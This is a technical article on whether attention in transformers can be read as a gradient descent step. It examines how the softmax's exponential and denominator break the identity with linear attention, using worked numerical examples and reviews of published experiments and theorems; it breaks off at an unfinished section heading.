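# Softmax and normalization as obstacles to reading attention as a gradient descent step

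## The identity between linear attention and a gradient step, and where softmax breaks it

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, use attention to combine information from different tokens (words and word fragments). Attention runs whenever a model reads a prompt, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains neural networks by changing their weights. It computes how the error on some training examples would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

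An old algebraic identity shows that a single layer of weights trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same output as a simple form of attention over its training examples. Since 2022, researchers have also applied this identity in the opposite direction to explain how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. On this reading, attention to the examples would amount to a training step that happens while the model processes the prompt. But the identity requires attention without the softmax, the function that turns raw similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and standard transformers use the softmax.

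### Attention and in-context learning

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation. Each attention layer multiplies a token's current representation by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. Training sets the entries of these matrices, which then stay fixed. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to a book's index and values to its text, since the index is good for finding the right page but contains none of the book's content.

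To process a token, the layer takes that token's query and forms its dot product with the key of every token so far, itself included. These dot products are the scores. The layer then applies the exponential function to each score, divides each result by the sum of them all, and uses the quotients as weights in an average of the values:

softmax attention(q) = Σ_i v_i exp(k_i·q) / Z(q), where Z(q) = Σ_j exp(k_j·q)

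The softmax consists of the exponential and the division by Z(q). The exponential sharpens differences between scores, so a token whose score is one point higher gets 2.72 times the weight. The division makes the weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values however long the prompt is.

Linear attention has neither the exponential nor the denominator:

linear attention(q) = Σ_i v_i (k_i·q)

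Here the score itself serves as the weight. It can be negative, and the weights can add up to anything.

The gradient reading is meant to explain in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by placing worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the question. A full set was typically 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as the prompt could hold. The model's weights never changed, yet its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations (zero-shot) to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full set (few-shot). Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognizes one from training. On the gradient reading, the model learns the task from the demonstrations by gradient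 descent.

### The dual form of a trained linear layer

A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W and outputs y = W x. Suppose the weights start at W_0 and gradient descent trains the layer on examples with inputs x_1, x_2, and so on.

The entry of W in row a and column b determines how much component b of the input contributes to component a of the output, and affects nothing else. If the loss, which measures the error, rises at rate g_a as output component a rises, it rises at rate g_a times x_b as that entry rises. The gradient on example i is therefore the outer product g_i ⊗ x_i, the matrix of every product of a component of g_i with a component of x_i. Gradient descent multiplies this matrix by the learning rate η, which sets the step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. If we define the error signal of example i as e_i = −η g_i, the change to the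 weights is e_i ⊗ x_i.

Adding up the changes from all the examples gives the trained weights, and applying those weights to a new input x takes two more lines:

W = W_0 + Σ_i e_i ⊗ x_i

W x = W_0 x + Σ_i (e_i ⊗ x_i) x

W x = W_0 x + Σ_i e_i (x_i·x)

The last line holds because (e_i ⊗ x_i) x is the vector e_i multiplied by the number x_i·x. The resulting sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. So we can compute the same output either by summing the outer products into a matrix and discarding the examples, or by keeping all the examples and attending to them.

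The identity holds whether the error signals come from one step on all the examples or from thousands of steps, as long as each e_i is the error signal computed when its example was used. In a long training run, though, later error signals depend on how earlier examples have already changed W. A single attention layer has no such dependence, because it computes each token's value independently of the others. It therefore corresponds most naturally to a single step, with every error signal computed at the starting weights.

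Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber state the identity in this form in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) and acknowledge that none of the mathematics is new. They credit Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr, who proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* (1964) that the perceptron, an early trainable classifier, was a case of their own method of potential functions. Textbooks on kernel machines (classifiers that compare a new input with stored examples) have repeated the result since, mostly for layers with a single output number. Irie and colleagues wrote it for full weight matrices and in terms of keys and values.

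They also applied the dual form to a small network. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and recorded every input that reached each layer, which gave 384,000 stored keys per layer. For each test image, they added up the attention weights on the training images of each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total was the right one for 84.7% of the images that the network classified correctly. The dual form is exact, so the identity also holds for the remaining 15.3%, but the totals leave out the values, which carry the size and sign of every error signal.

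If a new input is orthogonal to every training input, all the scores are zero and the output is W_0 x, the same as before training.

In this literature, "dual" refers to a correspondence between the forward computation of an attention layer and a training step on some other model. Ren and Liu (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* that this differs from the term's meaning in optimization theory, where the dual of a problem is a second problem whose solution bounds that of the first.

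### Reading the identity in reverse

The dual form rewrites a trained layer as attention. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tries to go in the other direction, from attention to a trained layer. The prompt has two parts, the demonstrations followed by the question and any text that belongs to it. We can call the second part the query's own prompt. For a token near the end of the question, with query q, the attention layer computes a softmax average over both parts.

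At this point Dai and colleagues remove the softmax and the scaling factor, an adjustment to the scores that the next paragraphs come to. They do it, in their words, "for ease of qualitative analysis". Linear attention is left, and a linear sum splits wherever one likes:

output(q) = Σ_own v_j (k_j·q) + Σ_demo v_i (k_i·q)

output(q) = (Σ_own v_j ⊗ k_j) q + (Σ_demo v_i ⊗ k_i) q

output(q) = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

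The first matrix, W_ZSL, is what linear attention would apply to the query if the prompt contained no demonstrations (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). The second, ΔW_ICL, comes from the demonstrations alone and has the same structure as the weight change in the dual form, with values in place of the error signals. Dai and colleagues call those values meta-gradients and describe in-context learning as implicit finetuning, meaning further training without any lasting change to the weights. They support this description with experiments on two GPT models, but the algebra has to hold independently of those experiments.

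Of their two changes, removing the scaling factor is harmless. Vaswani and colleagues divide every score by √d, where d is the number of components in a key. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. The division can be absorbed into the keys, because (k·q)/√d equals (k/√d)·q. A model with W_K divided by √d and no scaling factor therefore computes exactly the same function as the original, even with the softmax. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues, 2020) drops the factor for the same reason. In the linear version, the factor multiplies both W_ZSL and ΔW_ICL by the same constant, much as a smaller learning rate would.

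*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that without the softmax, one can multiply the values by the keys first and apply the query last, which compresses the whole prompt into one matrix of fixed size. A standard transformer keeps every key and value it has seen, so its store grows with the text. If linear attention gives the same outputs from a fixed matrix, it gains nothing from the growing store. Irie and Gershman conclude that the softmax makes that store useful by letting a query pick out a few items sharply from a great many. Gershman and colleagues describe the softmax as a separation operator, a function that pushes similar memories apart before retrieval. In linear attention, this operator is the identity, so it does not separate them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the mechanism of standard attention may be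 more complicated than their relaxed version.

Even without the softmax, the claim that linear attention is a gradient step is fairly weak, because any sum of outer products can be read as one if the loss is chosen afterwards. Irie and Gershman list the loss that fits plain linear attention. For each token it is −v·(W k), which falls as the output for key k lines up with v. Its gradient does not depend on W, so an example that the layer already handles well changes the weights as much as one that it gets wrong, unlike error correction in the usual sense. For the more familiar squared error, each value would have to equal η (y_i − W_0 x_i), the learning rate times the gap between a target and the layer's current output. Irie and Gershman describe hand-built matrices from von Oswald and colleagues that produce such values up to a sign. Whether the W_V of an ordinary language model does something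 similar is an empirical question. Ren and Liu object that Dai and colleagues never specify the loss or the training data, which leaves the comparison closer to a formal resemblance.

Still, the reverse reading does make the substantive claim that, for a fixed prompt, ΔW_ICL is the same matrix for every query. The query is multiplied by this matrix but does not change it. That is what it means for the demonstrations to have updated a weight, and it is the property to check for when softmax is restored.

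### A three-token example

In the smallest useful case, keys, values and queries are single numbers, so a weight matrix is also a single number. The example prompt contains two demonstrations, with (k, v) = (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and one token of the query's own prompt, with (k, v) = (1, 1).

Linear attention gives W_ZSL = 1 × 1 = 1 from the own-prompt token and ΔW_ICL = 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2 from the demonstrations. The output is (1 + 2) q, which is 3 for the query q = 1 and 6 for q = 2.

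A training step produces the same numbers. Suppose a one-weight layer starts at W_0 = 1 and is trained on two examples, an input of 1 with target 3 and an input of −1 with target −1. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 1. The layer outputs 1 on the first example, so the error signal is 2, and −1 on the second, so the error signal is 0. The weight moves from 1 to 1 + 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3. The demonstration with value 0 corresponds to the second example, which doesn't change the weight because the layer already gets it right.

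Now we put the softmax back. For q = 1 the three scores are 1, −1 and 1, and their exponentials are 2.72, 0.37 and 2.72. Multiplying each exponential by its value and adding gives 8.15. The denominator is the sum of the exponentials, 5.80, so the output is 1.405. For q = 2 the scores double to 2, −2 and 2, and the same steps give 22.17 over 14.91, or 1.486.

| | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3 | 6 |
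| Exponential weights, no denominator | 8.15 | 22.17 |
| Denominator Z(q) | 5.80 | 14.91 |
| Softmax attention | 1.405 | 1.486 |

A weight of 1.405 would reproduce the softmax output at q = 1, but at q = 2 it would give 2.81, nearly twice the softmax output, so no single weight multiplied by q yields both outputs. At q = 0, linear attention outputs zero, as would any weight matrix, but softmax attention gives all three tokens equal weight and outputs 1, the mean of the values. In the dual form, by contrast, the training examples contribute nothing when an input is orthogonal to all of them, and only W_0 x remains.

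### Two obstacles, not one

The exponential and the denominator in softmax break the identity with a gradient step in different ways, so treating softmax as a single nonlinearity to keep or drop obscures the difference. The example is small enough to show each effect separately.

With the exponential alone, the output is no longer linear in the query. Doubling q from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.72, whereas a weight matrix would multiply it by 2. But the output is still a sum with one term per token, and no term depends on any other token. At q = 1 the own-prompt token contributes 2.72 and the demonstrations contribute 5.44, and removing the demonstrations leaves the own-prompt token's contribution at 2.72. The output is therefore still the zero-shot output plus a contribution from the demonstrations, which is half of what Dai and colleagues wanted. However, neither part can be written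 as a matrix times q. The standard proposal for restoring that form is a feature map, which replaces q with a longer vector φ(q).

The softmax denominator Z(q) prevents the output from being written as a fixed zero-shot term plus an update, because every token contributes to Z(q) and so changes the weight of every other token. With no demonstrations, the own-prompt token has all the weight and the softmax output is 1. With demonstrations, the same token contributes only 0.468 at q = 1 and 0.495 at q = 2. Adding demonstrations therefore shrinks the zero-shot term by a factor that depends on the query.

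The demonstration with value 0 shows this best. In the gradient reading, its error signal is zero, so it adds nothing to ΔW_ICL. It also adds nothing to the exponential sum, because its weight is multiplied by 0, but it adds 0.37 to the denominator at q = 1. Without it, the two remaining tokens have equal keys and share the weight equally, so the softmax output is 1.5 for every query. Including it lowers the output to 1.405 at q = 1 and 1.486 at q = 2, even though it contributes no gradient.

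The denominator breaks linearity even without the exponential. Suppose we keep the plain scores of linear attention and divide by their sum. At q = 1 the scores add up to 1 and the output is 3/1 = 3. At q = 2 they add up to 2 and the output is 6/2 = 3. The query cancels out, so again no single weight times q gives both outputs.

The formulas in this literature already separate the exponential from the denominator. Choromanski and colleagues, and later Ren and Liu, write the attention weights as a matrix of exponentials multiplied by the inverse of a diagonal matrix that holds the denominators. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) interprets both factors as parts of a gradient step, with the exponential as a kernel (a similarity function that replaces the dot product) and the denominator as part of a learning rate that adapts to the context. Anyone who accounts for the exponential therefore still has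 to account for the denominator.

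## The view that softmax can be set aside

Early work on reading attention as a gradient descent step dropped softmax's exponential and denominator, and relied on experiments to show that little was lost. Some researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks, where they could inspect what each layer had learned to compute. Dai and colleagues worked out the algebra for linear attention, then ran experiments on GPT models that used softmax.

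### Small transformers trained on regression

The best evidence for this view is in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which calls the omission of softmax the "first (and only) departure" from the standard attention layer. The paper gives hand-built weights with which one linear attention layer performs one gradient step. Each demonstration is a single token that holds an input x_i and its target y_i. W_K and W_Q keep the input and discard the target, so a demonstration's score is x_i·x, where x is the query input. W_V turns the token into W_0 x_i − y_i, the error of a linear model with starting weights W_0. The matrix P multiplies the score-weighted sum of these errors by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number of demonstrations. The query token's target slot then holds the prediction (W_0 + ΔW) x up to a sign, where ΔW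 is the gradient step on the mean squared error.

Hand-built weights only show that such a layer can exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained layers from random starting weights. Each training task used a new random linear function, with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. A trained linear layer reached the same loss as one gradient step with a tuned learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weight matrices matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave the same loss. These results would be hard to explain if the layer had learned some other algorithm.

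Softmax layers did worse. A single softmax head (one of the copies of attention that run in parallel within a layer) could not match the gradient step, and tuning the learning rate and initialization made no significant difference. Von Oswald and colleagues' explanation starts from the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s, which holds for small scores s. Under this approximation, the softmax weight of a demonstration is proportional to 1 + s. The s gives linear attention, but the 1 adds in every value equally, regardless of the query. A second head with scores s′ can cancel this offset, because (1 + s) − (1 + s′) = s − s′. Trained two-head layers learned roughly this cancellation and came much closer to gradient descent than single heads did, but they still had difficulty matching its loss.

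The cancellation also assumes that the rest of the layer can absorb the denominators. The three-token example shows how strong this assumption is. If one head uses the scores 0.1 kq, another uses −0.1 kq, and the layer subtracts their outputs, the result is 0.133 at q = 1 and 0.264 at q = 2, very close to the doubling that a weight matrix would give. If the demonstration with value 0 is removed, each head outputs 1.5 for every query, and the difference is 0. Linear attention with the same scores would give 0.6 at q = 1 with or without that demonstration. The second head makes the output almost linear in the query, but because of the denominators, the output is nonzero only when a demonstration with no error signal is present.

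Softmax also turned out to be useful. When inputs and targets arrived in separate tokens, as they do in ordinary text, a two-layer transformer first had to copy each target next to its input. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train this transformer with linear attention throughout and had to put softmax in the first layer. The trained model matched one gradient step, not two, which is consistent with one layer copying and the other learning. They speculated that the performance lost to softmax would be negligible in deep and wide transformers. They also expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

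### Linear attention as a minimal model

A simplified model can be useful without being exact. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, looked for the simplest model that still shows why transformers are hard to train. The best-known sign of this difficulty is that Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, works far better on transformers than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

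Three-layer linear transformers with no softmax or feedforward layers, trained on regression tasks with five-dimensional inputs and 5 or 20 demonstrations, showed the same gap between Adam and SGD as full transformers. They also showed the same heavy-tailed gradient noise, meaning that very large errors in the estimated gradient are fairly common. In both kinds of model, a standard measure of uneven curvature in the loss was higher under SGD than under Adam, 1.4 to 3.5 times as high in full transformers and 1.6 to 9.6 times as high in linear ones.

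This is decent evidence that softmax is not what makes transformers hard to train. It is less relevant to the gradient reading, which concerns what fixed weights do with a prompt rather than how those weights change in training. Ahn and colleagues caution that regression data may not capture the features of language.

One of their reasons for removing softmax counts against treating linear and softmax attention as interchangeable. They found that linear attention suits linear regression much better, with a loss that falls far faster than under softmax. They cite von Oswald and colleagues for the claim that a softmax transformer needs twice as many heads to match a linear one, but in the cited appendix, von Oswald and colleagues report that two heads still struggle to match a gradient step.

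Later comparisons suggest that whether softmax or linear attention performs better depends on the task. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) also finds that linear attention does better on in-context regression, by a margin that shrinks as prompts get longer. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, softmax does better on in-context classification. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error on single-location regression, where the answer depends on one token that the model has to find, and that linear attention does not. The early studies mostly used linear regression, which is close to the most favorable test for linear attention.

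The gradient reading still guides modeling choices. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses the idea that each layer performs one gradient step to motivate studying transformers whose layers all share the same weights.

### What Dai and colleagues measured

Dai and colleagues were the first to look for gradient descent in ordinary pretrained language models. They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets: four on sentiment, one on news topics and one on whether a statement follows from a text. They ran each model with no demonstrations, with up to 32 in the prompt, and after finetuning on the same demonstrations.

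To keep the comparison close, they finetuned only W_K and W_V, in a single pass through the demonstrations in prompt order. They chose the demonstrations from seven random seeds and the learning rate from, in most cases, 36 options, keeping those that gave the best validation accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy averaged about 55% zero-shot, 64% after finetuning and just over 75% with demonstrations in the prompt.

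They then compared the finetuned model with the prompted one on four measures, averaged here over the six datasets:

| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline (1.3B, 2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the examples corrected by finetuning that demonstrations also correct | 85.56% | 89.39% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.002, −0.001 (random changes) |
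| Similarity of the scores on the query's own prompt | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338, 0.355 (before finetuning) |
| Agreement in how attention ranks the demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.000, 0.000 (random weights) |

The high recall figures in the top row partly reflect accuracy. Recall takes the examples that the model gets wrong zero-shot but right after finetuning, and measures the share it also gets right with demonstrations. On SST2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time with demonstrations, and its recall was 91.84%. A method unrelated to finetuning but equally accurate could score about as well. On two datasets, recall was well above accuracy (66.67% against 45.0% on SST5, for instance), so the effects of finetuning and demonstrations do overlap somewhat, though perhaps only because both fix the easier examples.

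Dai and colleagues compared how demonstrations and finetuning each changed the attention outputs from their zero-shot values, by computing the cosine between the two changes. A cosine of 1 means that the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated, so the values of 0.186 and 0.225 are positive but small.

None of this isolates the effect of softmax, because every comparison is between two runs of the same softmax model. Two of the measures could hardly detect that effect, because the similarity of scores uses the numbers from before the softmax, and the agreement in ranking depends only on the order of the tokens, which softmax leaves unchanged within a head. Dai and colleagues did not compare the outputs of softmax attention and linear attention in the same layer on the same prompt, which would measure the error of the relaxation. They also did not try the alternative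 of checking whether the demonstrations contribute the same matrix ΔW_ICL for different queries.

They also tried to use the theory to improve the architecture. Momentum is a training technique that keeps a running average of past gradients. By analogy, they added a running average of past values to softmax attention, and the average accuracy of a 350-million-parameter GPT on six in-context learning tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the gradients in the dual form are outer products of values and keys, so true momentum on the weight matrix would multiply each past value by its score k·q. The term they added contains neither keys nor query, so it gives the model a fixed preference for recent tokens, which they acknowledge was already known to help language modeling.

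### Replies from tests on pretrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added as a control the same network with random, untrained weights, which cannot learn in context. On four of five datasets, the untrained network's changes in attention output resembled those of finetuning at least as closely as the trained model's did. On SST2, for example, the similarity was 0.09 for the untrained network and 0.05 for the trained one.

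Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting, which can create similarity out of noise. Suppose two outputs are z + r and z + r′, where z is the zero-shot output and r and r′ are unrelated random vectors, each √3 times as long as z. In a space of many dimensions, r and r′ are almost perpendicular to z and to each other, so both sums are about twice as long as z. After scaling and subtracting, the two changes are proportional to r − z and r′ − z. The shared −z gives them a cosine of about 1/4, higher than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the average that Deutch and colleagues measured on the six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

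The measure of score similarity had a related problem, because it compared the scores themselves and not how they changed. Correcting this lowered the average similarity from 0.435 to 0.267. On some datasets, the trained model's corrected similarity was still clearly higher than the untrained model's (0.31 against 0.05 on SST5), so some correspondence remained.

Dai and colleagues defended the relaxation by saying that their experiments supported the account well. That defense is weak if an untrained network gets similar scores on the main measure of representations.

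Deutch and colleagues also note that finetuning sends information backward from later layers to earlier ones, which a forward pass cannot do. When they tried a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction, the similarity of output changes rose from 0.102 to 0.167. For simplicity, their variant differentiates through the softmax, although they concede that a single attention layer could not plausibly compute that derivative.

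Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B on four datasets. They compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with the ten after finetuning on the same demonstrations. These two sets overlapped clearly less than the sets from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Finetuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on news topics rose from 0.42 with 8 demonstrations to 0.69 with 512. These differences were measured on whole networks, so softmax is only one of many possible causes.

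Most of their other objections would apply with or without softmax. In-context learning depends on the order of the demonstrations, whereas a gradient step on the whole batch does not. But once the keys and values are fixed, softmax attention doesn't depend on order either, so the sensitivity must come from elsewhere, such as position information and earlier layers in which later demonstrations attend to previous ones. Deutch and colleagues reply that one can run gradient descent on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. However, Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning is also more sensitive to order than SGD.

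Shen and colleagues also calculated that the hand-built W_K and W_Q would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction, so the individual matrices could be much denser.

One objection suggests that dropping softmax discards something useful. The hand-built matrix P contains η/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so P would have to change with N even though its weights are fixed after training. Shen and colleagues ask how a model could learn such a matrix. Softmax attention does the division without changing its weights, because its normalizer Z(q) is close to the number of tokens when the scores are small.

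### Evidence from newer models

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured the error from dropping softmax when a pretrained language model's attention is read as a gradient descent step, though a few have come close.

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, tested the gradient reading on Pythia-1b and Llama-3.2-3B. They ranked training examples by how often each one improved the model's answers when placed in the prompt, and then by how often a real gradient step on it improved them. When the examples and the test questions were both instructions to follow, the two rankings correlated at 0.61 for Pythia and 0.36 for Llama. When the examples came from question answering or raw text, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.26. Jiao and colleagues list linear attention among the theory's major assumptions, but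 their experiment tests all of those assumptions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of softmax.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that one can also keep softmax and still have an exact weight update. They place the update in the feedforward layer that follows attention. Let W be the first weight matrix of that layer, A the attention output without the demonstrations, and δA the change that the demonstrations cause. Adding the matrix (W δA) Aᵀ / ‖A‖² to W gives the same result as putting the demonstrations in the prompt, because multiplying this matrix by A gives W δA.

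Because A and δA both depend on the query, each query gets its own update instead of sharing the single ΔW_ICL of the gradient reading. Dherin and colleagues can write their updates as gradient descent only by choosing the loss afterwards. To recover an ordinary gradient step on the squared error, they too have to assume linear attention.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from work on making attention faster. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) altered the softmax in ten pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, without retraining them. Some crude approximations barely raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. Rounding the scores in each row of attention to a grid with 32 intervals raised it by less than 1% in all ten models, and discarding the lower half of the weights in each row raised it by only 0.131% in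 Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Replacing the exponential with a linear function of the rounded score raised the loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 8.33, which multiplies perplexity by about 4,000. In a separate test, giving equal weight to all tokens with above-average scores hurt the model's predictions even when only one layer was changed, and this was true for each of the 28 layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested a slightly different relaxation from the one Dai and colleagues made, because they kept the denominator. They also tried only one linear function, and they measured predictions on ordinary text rather than learning from demonstrations. The damage may also build up across layers. Still, removing half of the model's attention weights barely affects it, while making the exponential linear stops it from working, so it is hard to regard the exponential as a detail.

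Retraining can repair much of the damage caused by replacing softmax. *Flexformer* (2026) reports that replacing softmax in RoBERTa, an older language model, with unbiased linear approximations severely degraded performance, but training the replacement to imitate the original attention weights restored almost all of it. Linear attention may therefore be a reasonable model of what a transformer could learn to do, but it is a poor guide to what an existing softmax model computes.

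## The view that a kernel feature map restores the gradient step

The gradient reading would still hold if softmax attention were linear in some longer vector computed from the query, rather than in the query itself. Kernel methods provide such a vector, and Ren and Liu use it to prove that a softmax attention layer gives the same output as a larger linear layer after one gradient step. Their proof fully accounts for the exponential but not for the denominator, because it needs a different gradient step for each query.

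### From exponential weights back to linear attention

A kernel is a similarity function K(k, q) that equals a dot product of transformed vectors, φ(k)·φ(q). The transformation φ is its feature map. If φ leaves every vector unchanged, the kernel is the ordinary dot product, which gives linear attention.

The exponential of a score is also a kernel. When keys and queries are single numbers, its Taylor series is

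exp(kq) = 1 + kq + (kq)²/2! + (kq)³/3! + …

Every term splits into a factor that contains only k and a matching factor that contains only q. The cubic term, for example, is k³/√3! times q³/√3!. Listing these factors gives the feature map:

φ(x) = (1, x, x²/√2!, x³/√3!, …)

exp(kq) = φ(k)·φ(q)

The list of features is infinite, although the sum always converges. If keys have d components, the term of degree n needs all dⁿ products of n components. With d = 64, the cubic term takes 262,144 entries. The algebra can use the full list, but a computer program has to use a finite approximation.

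We can now put φ(k_i) and φ(q) in place of k_i and q in linear attention:

Σ_i v_i exp(k_i·q) = Σ_i v_i (φ(k_i)·φ(q)) = (Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)) φ(q)

The matrix in parentheses is a sum of outer products, like the weight change in the dual form, with φ(k_i) as the training inputs. It does not contain the query, so the numerator of softmax attention is exactly what a trained linear layer would output.

In the three-token example, the own-prompt token adds φ(1) to the weights and the demonstrations add 2φ(1) + 0φ(−1), for a total of 3φ(1). The output is 3φ(1)·φ(q), or 3 exp(q), which is 8.15 at q = 1 and 22.17 at q = 2. These match the earlier results for exponential weights without a denominator. The same weight vector, 3φ(1), produces both outputs when multiplied by φ(q), which no single weight multiplied by q could do.

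Unlike in ordinary linear attention, φ(k) and φ(q) are never orthogonal, because the exponential is never zero. Every demonstration with a nonzero value therefore contributes to every query. At q = 0 all the demonstrations count equally because of the constant 1 at the start of φ, the same offset that the two-head layers of von Oswald and colleagues learned to cancel.

### Ren and Liu's theorem

Ren and Liu define a dual model, a linear layer that acts on the features of its input:

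f(x) = W φ(x)

The demonstrations supply its training set. For each demonstration token x_i, the training input is the key W_K x_i and the label is the value W_V x_i. The loss is

L = −(1/ηD) Σ_i (W_V x_i)·W φ(W_K x_i)

where η is the learning rate and D is, in their words, "a constant". The theorem is that if the dual model takes one gradient step on this loss and then receives the query q as its test input, its prediction equals the output of the softmax attention layer.

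The theorem supplies the loss and the training data that Dai and colleagues left unspecified. Unlike the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, it doesn't require hand-built weights or tokens that combine an input with its target. W_K, W_Q and W_V can be any matrices.

The proof is short. With k_i and v_i for the keys and values, the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂W = −(1/ηD) Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)

Gradient descent multiplies this by η and subtracts it from the initial weights W_0. The learning rate cancels, because the loss already contains 1/η:

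W = W_0 + (1/D) Σ_i v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)

The prediction for the query is therefore

W φ(q) = W_0 φ(q) + (1/D) (Σ_demo v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)) φ(q)

On the attention side, Ren and Liu write the exponentials as dot products of features and separate the query's own prompt from the demonstrations:

softmax attention(q) = (1/Z(q)) (Σ_own v_j ⊗ φ(k_j)) φ(q) + (1/Z(q)) (Σ_demo v_i ⊗ φ(k_i)) φ(q)

The two expressions are equal if D = Z(q) and the initial weights are

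W_0 = (1/Z(q)) Σ_own v_j ⊗ φ(k_j)

That completes the proof. The initial weights take the place of W_ZSL, and the gradient step takes the place of ΔW_ICL.

The loss is the one Irie and Gershman list for plain linear attention, with φ(k) instead of k and an extra factor of 1/(ηD). Ren and Liu compare the loss to cosine similarity, but it does not normalize the vectors, and they acknowledge that larger weights could lower it without limit. As in the linear case, the gradient doesn't depend on W.

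### Why D is not a constant

The paper's appendix defines D as the sum of φ(k)·φ(q) over every token in the prompt, which is Z(q). D is therefore constant only once both the prompt and the query are fixed. This means one needs the test input to write down the training loss, whereas one can ordinarily train a model before knowing the test input.

The three-token example shows how much this matters. We can build Ren and Liu's dual model once for q = 1 and once for q = 2, and then give each model both queries:

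| | Dual model built for q = 1 | Dual model built for q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5.80 | 14.91 |
| Initial weights W_0 | 0.172 φ(1) | 0.067 φ(1) |
| Gradient step | 0.345 φ(1) | 0.134 φ(1) |
| Output at q = 1 (softmax: 1.405) | 1.405 | 0.547 |
| Output at q = 2 (softmax: 1.486) | 3.819 | 1.486 |

Each dual model gives the correct output only for its own query. The first one outputs 3.819 at q = 2, although a softmax average cannot exceed the largest value in the prompt, which is at most 2. The demonstrations have therefore not produced a single update that works for every query, contrary to the substantive claim of the gradient reading.

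The initial weights have the same problem. Ren and Liu interpret W_0 as the information available without demonstrations, and describe different sets of demonstrations as gradient steps "in different directions from the same initialization". But W_0 also contains 1/Z(q), which depends on the demonstrations, so changing them changes the starting point as well as the step. Without demonstrations, W_0 at q = 1 would be 0.368 φ(1), more than twice the value in the table.

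Ren and Liu themselves have to correct for this when they extend the theorem to several attention layers. The next layer also needs outputs for the demonstration tokens, each of which has its own query and denominator D_i. To get these outputs from the dual model built for the final query, they subtract the initial model's prediction, because the demonstrations do not attend to the query token in this setup. They then multiply the difference by D/D_i, which would always be 1 if D were the same for every query.

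One could try to absorb the denominator into the feature map by using φ(q)/Z(q) as the features of the query. A single weight matrix would then work for all queries. However, the features would depend on the demonstrations, whereas an ordinary gradient step uses features that are fixed before the training examples are given.

A similar difficulty appears when Ren and Liu add the feedforward layer, which uses the ReLU function to replace negative numbers with zero. They represent ReLU as a fixed matrix that records which units are active, and they multiply the training labels by this matrix. But which units are active depends on the attention output for the query, so the training labels depend on the answer that the dual model is supposed to compute.

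The theorem still shows that, for a fixed set of tokens, the dual models for different queries are all multiples of one another. In the table, their weights are 3φ(1) divided by 5.80 or by 14.91. So the keys and values determine the direction of the update, and the query affects only a single scaling factor. This is a much stronger result than the existence of some matrix that maps φ(q) to the right output, since such a matrix would exist for any output. A gradient account of softmax still has to explain the scaling factor, 1/Z(q).

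The theorem cannot show that trained transformers have learned to do gradient descent, though. Ren and Liu point out that it holds for an attention layer with random weights. It rewrites the attention formula, so it applies whether or not a model can learn from demonstrations.

### The experimental check

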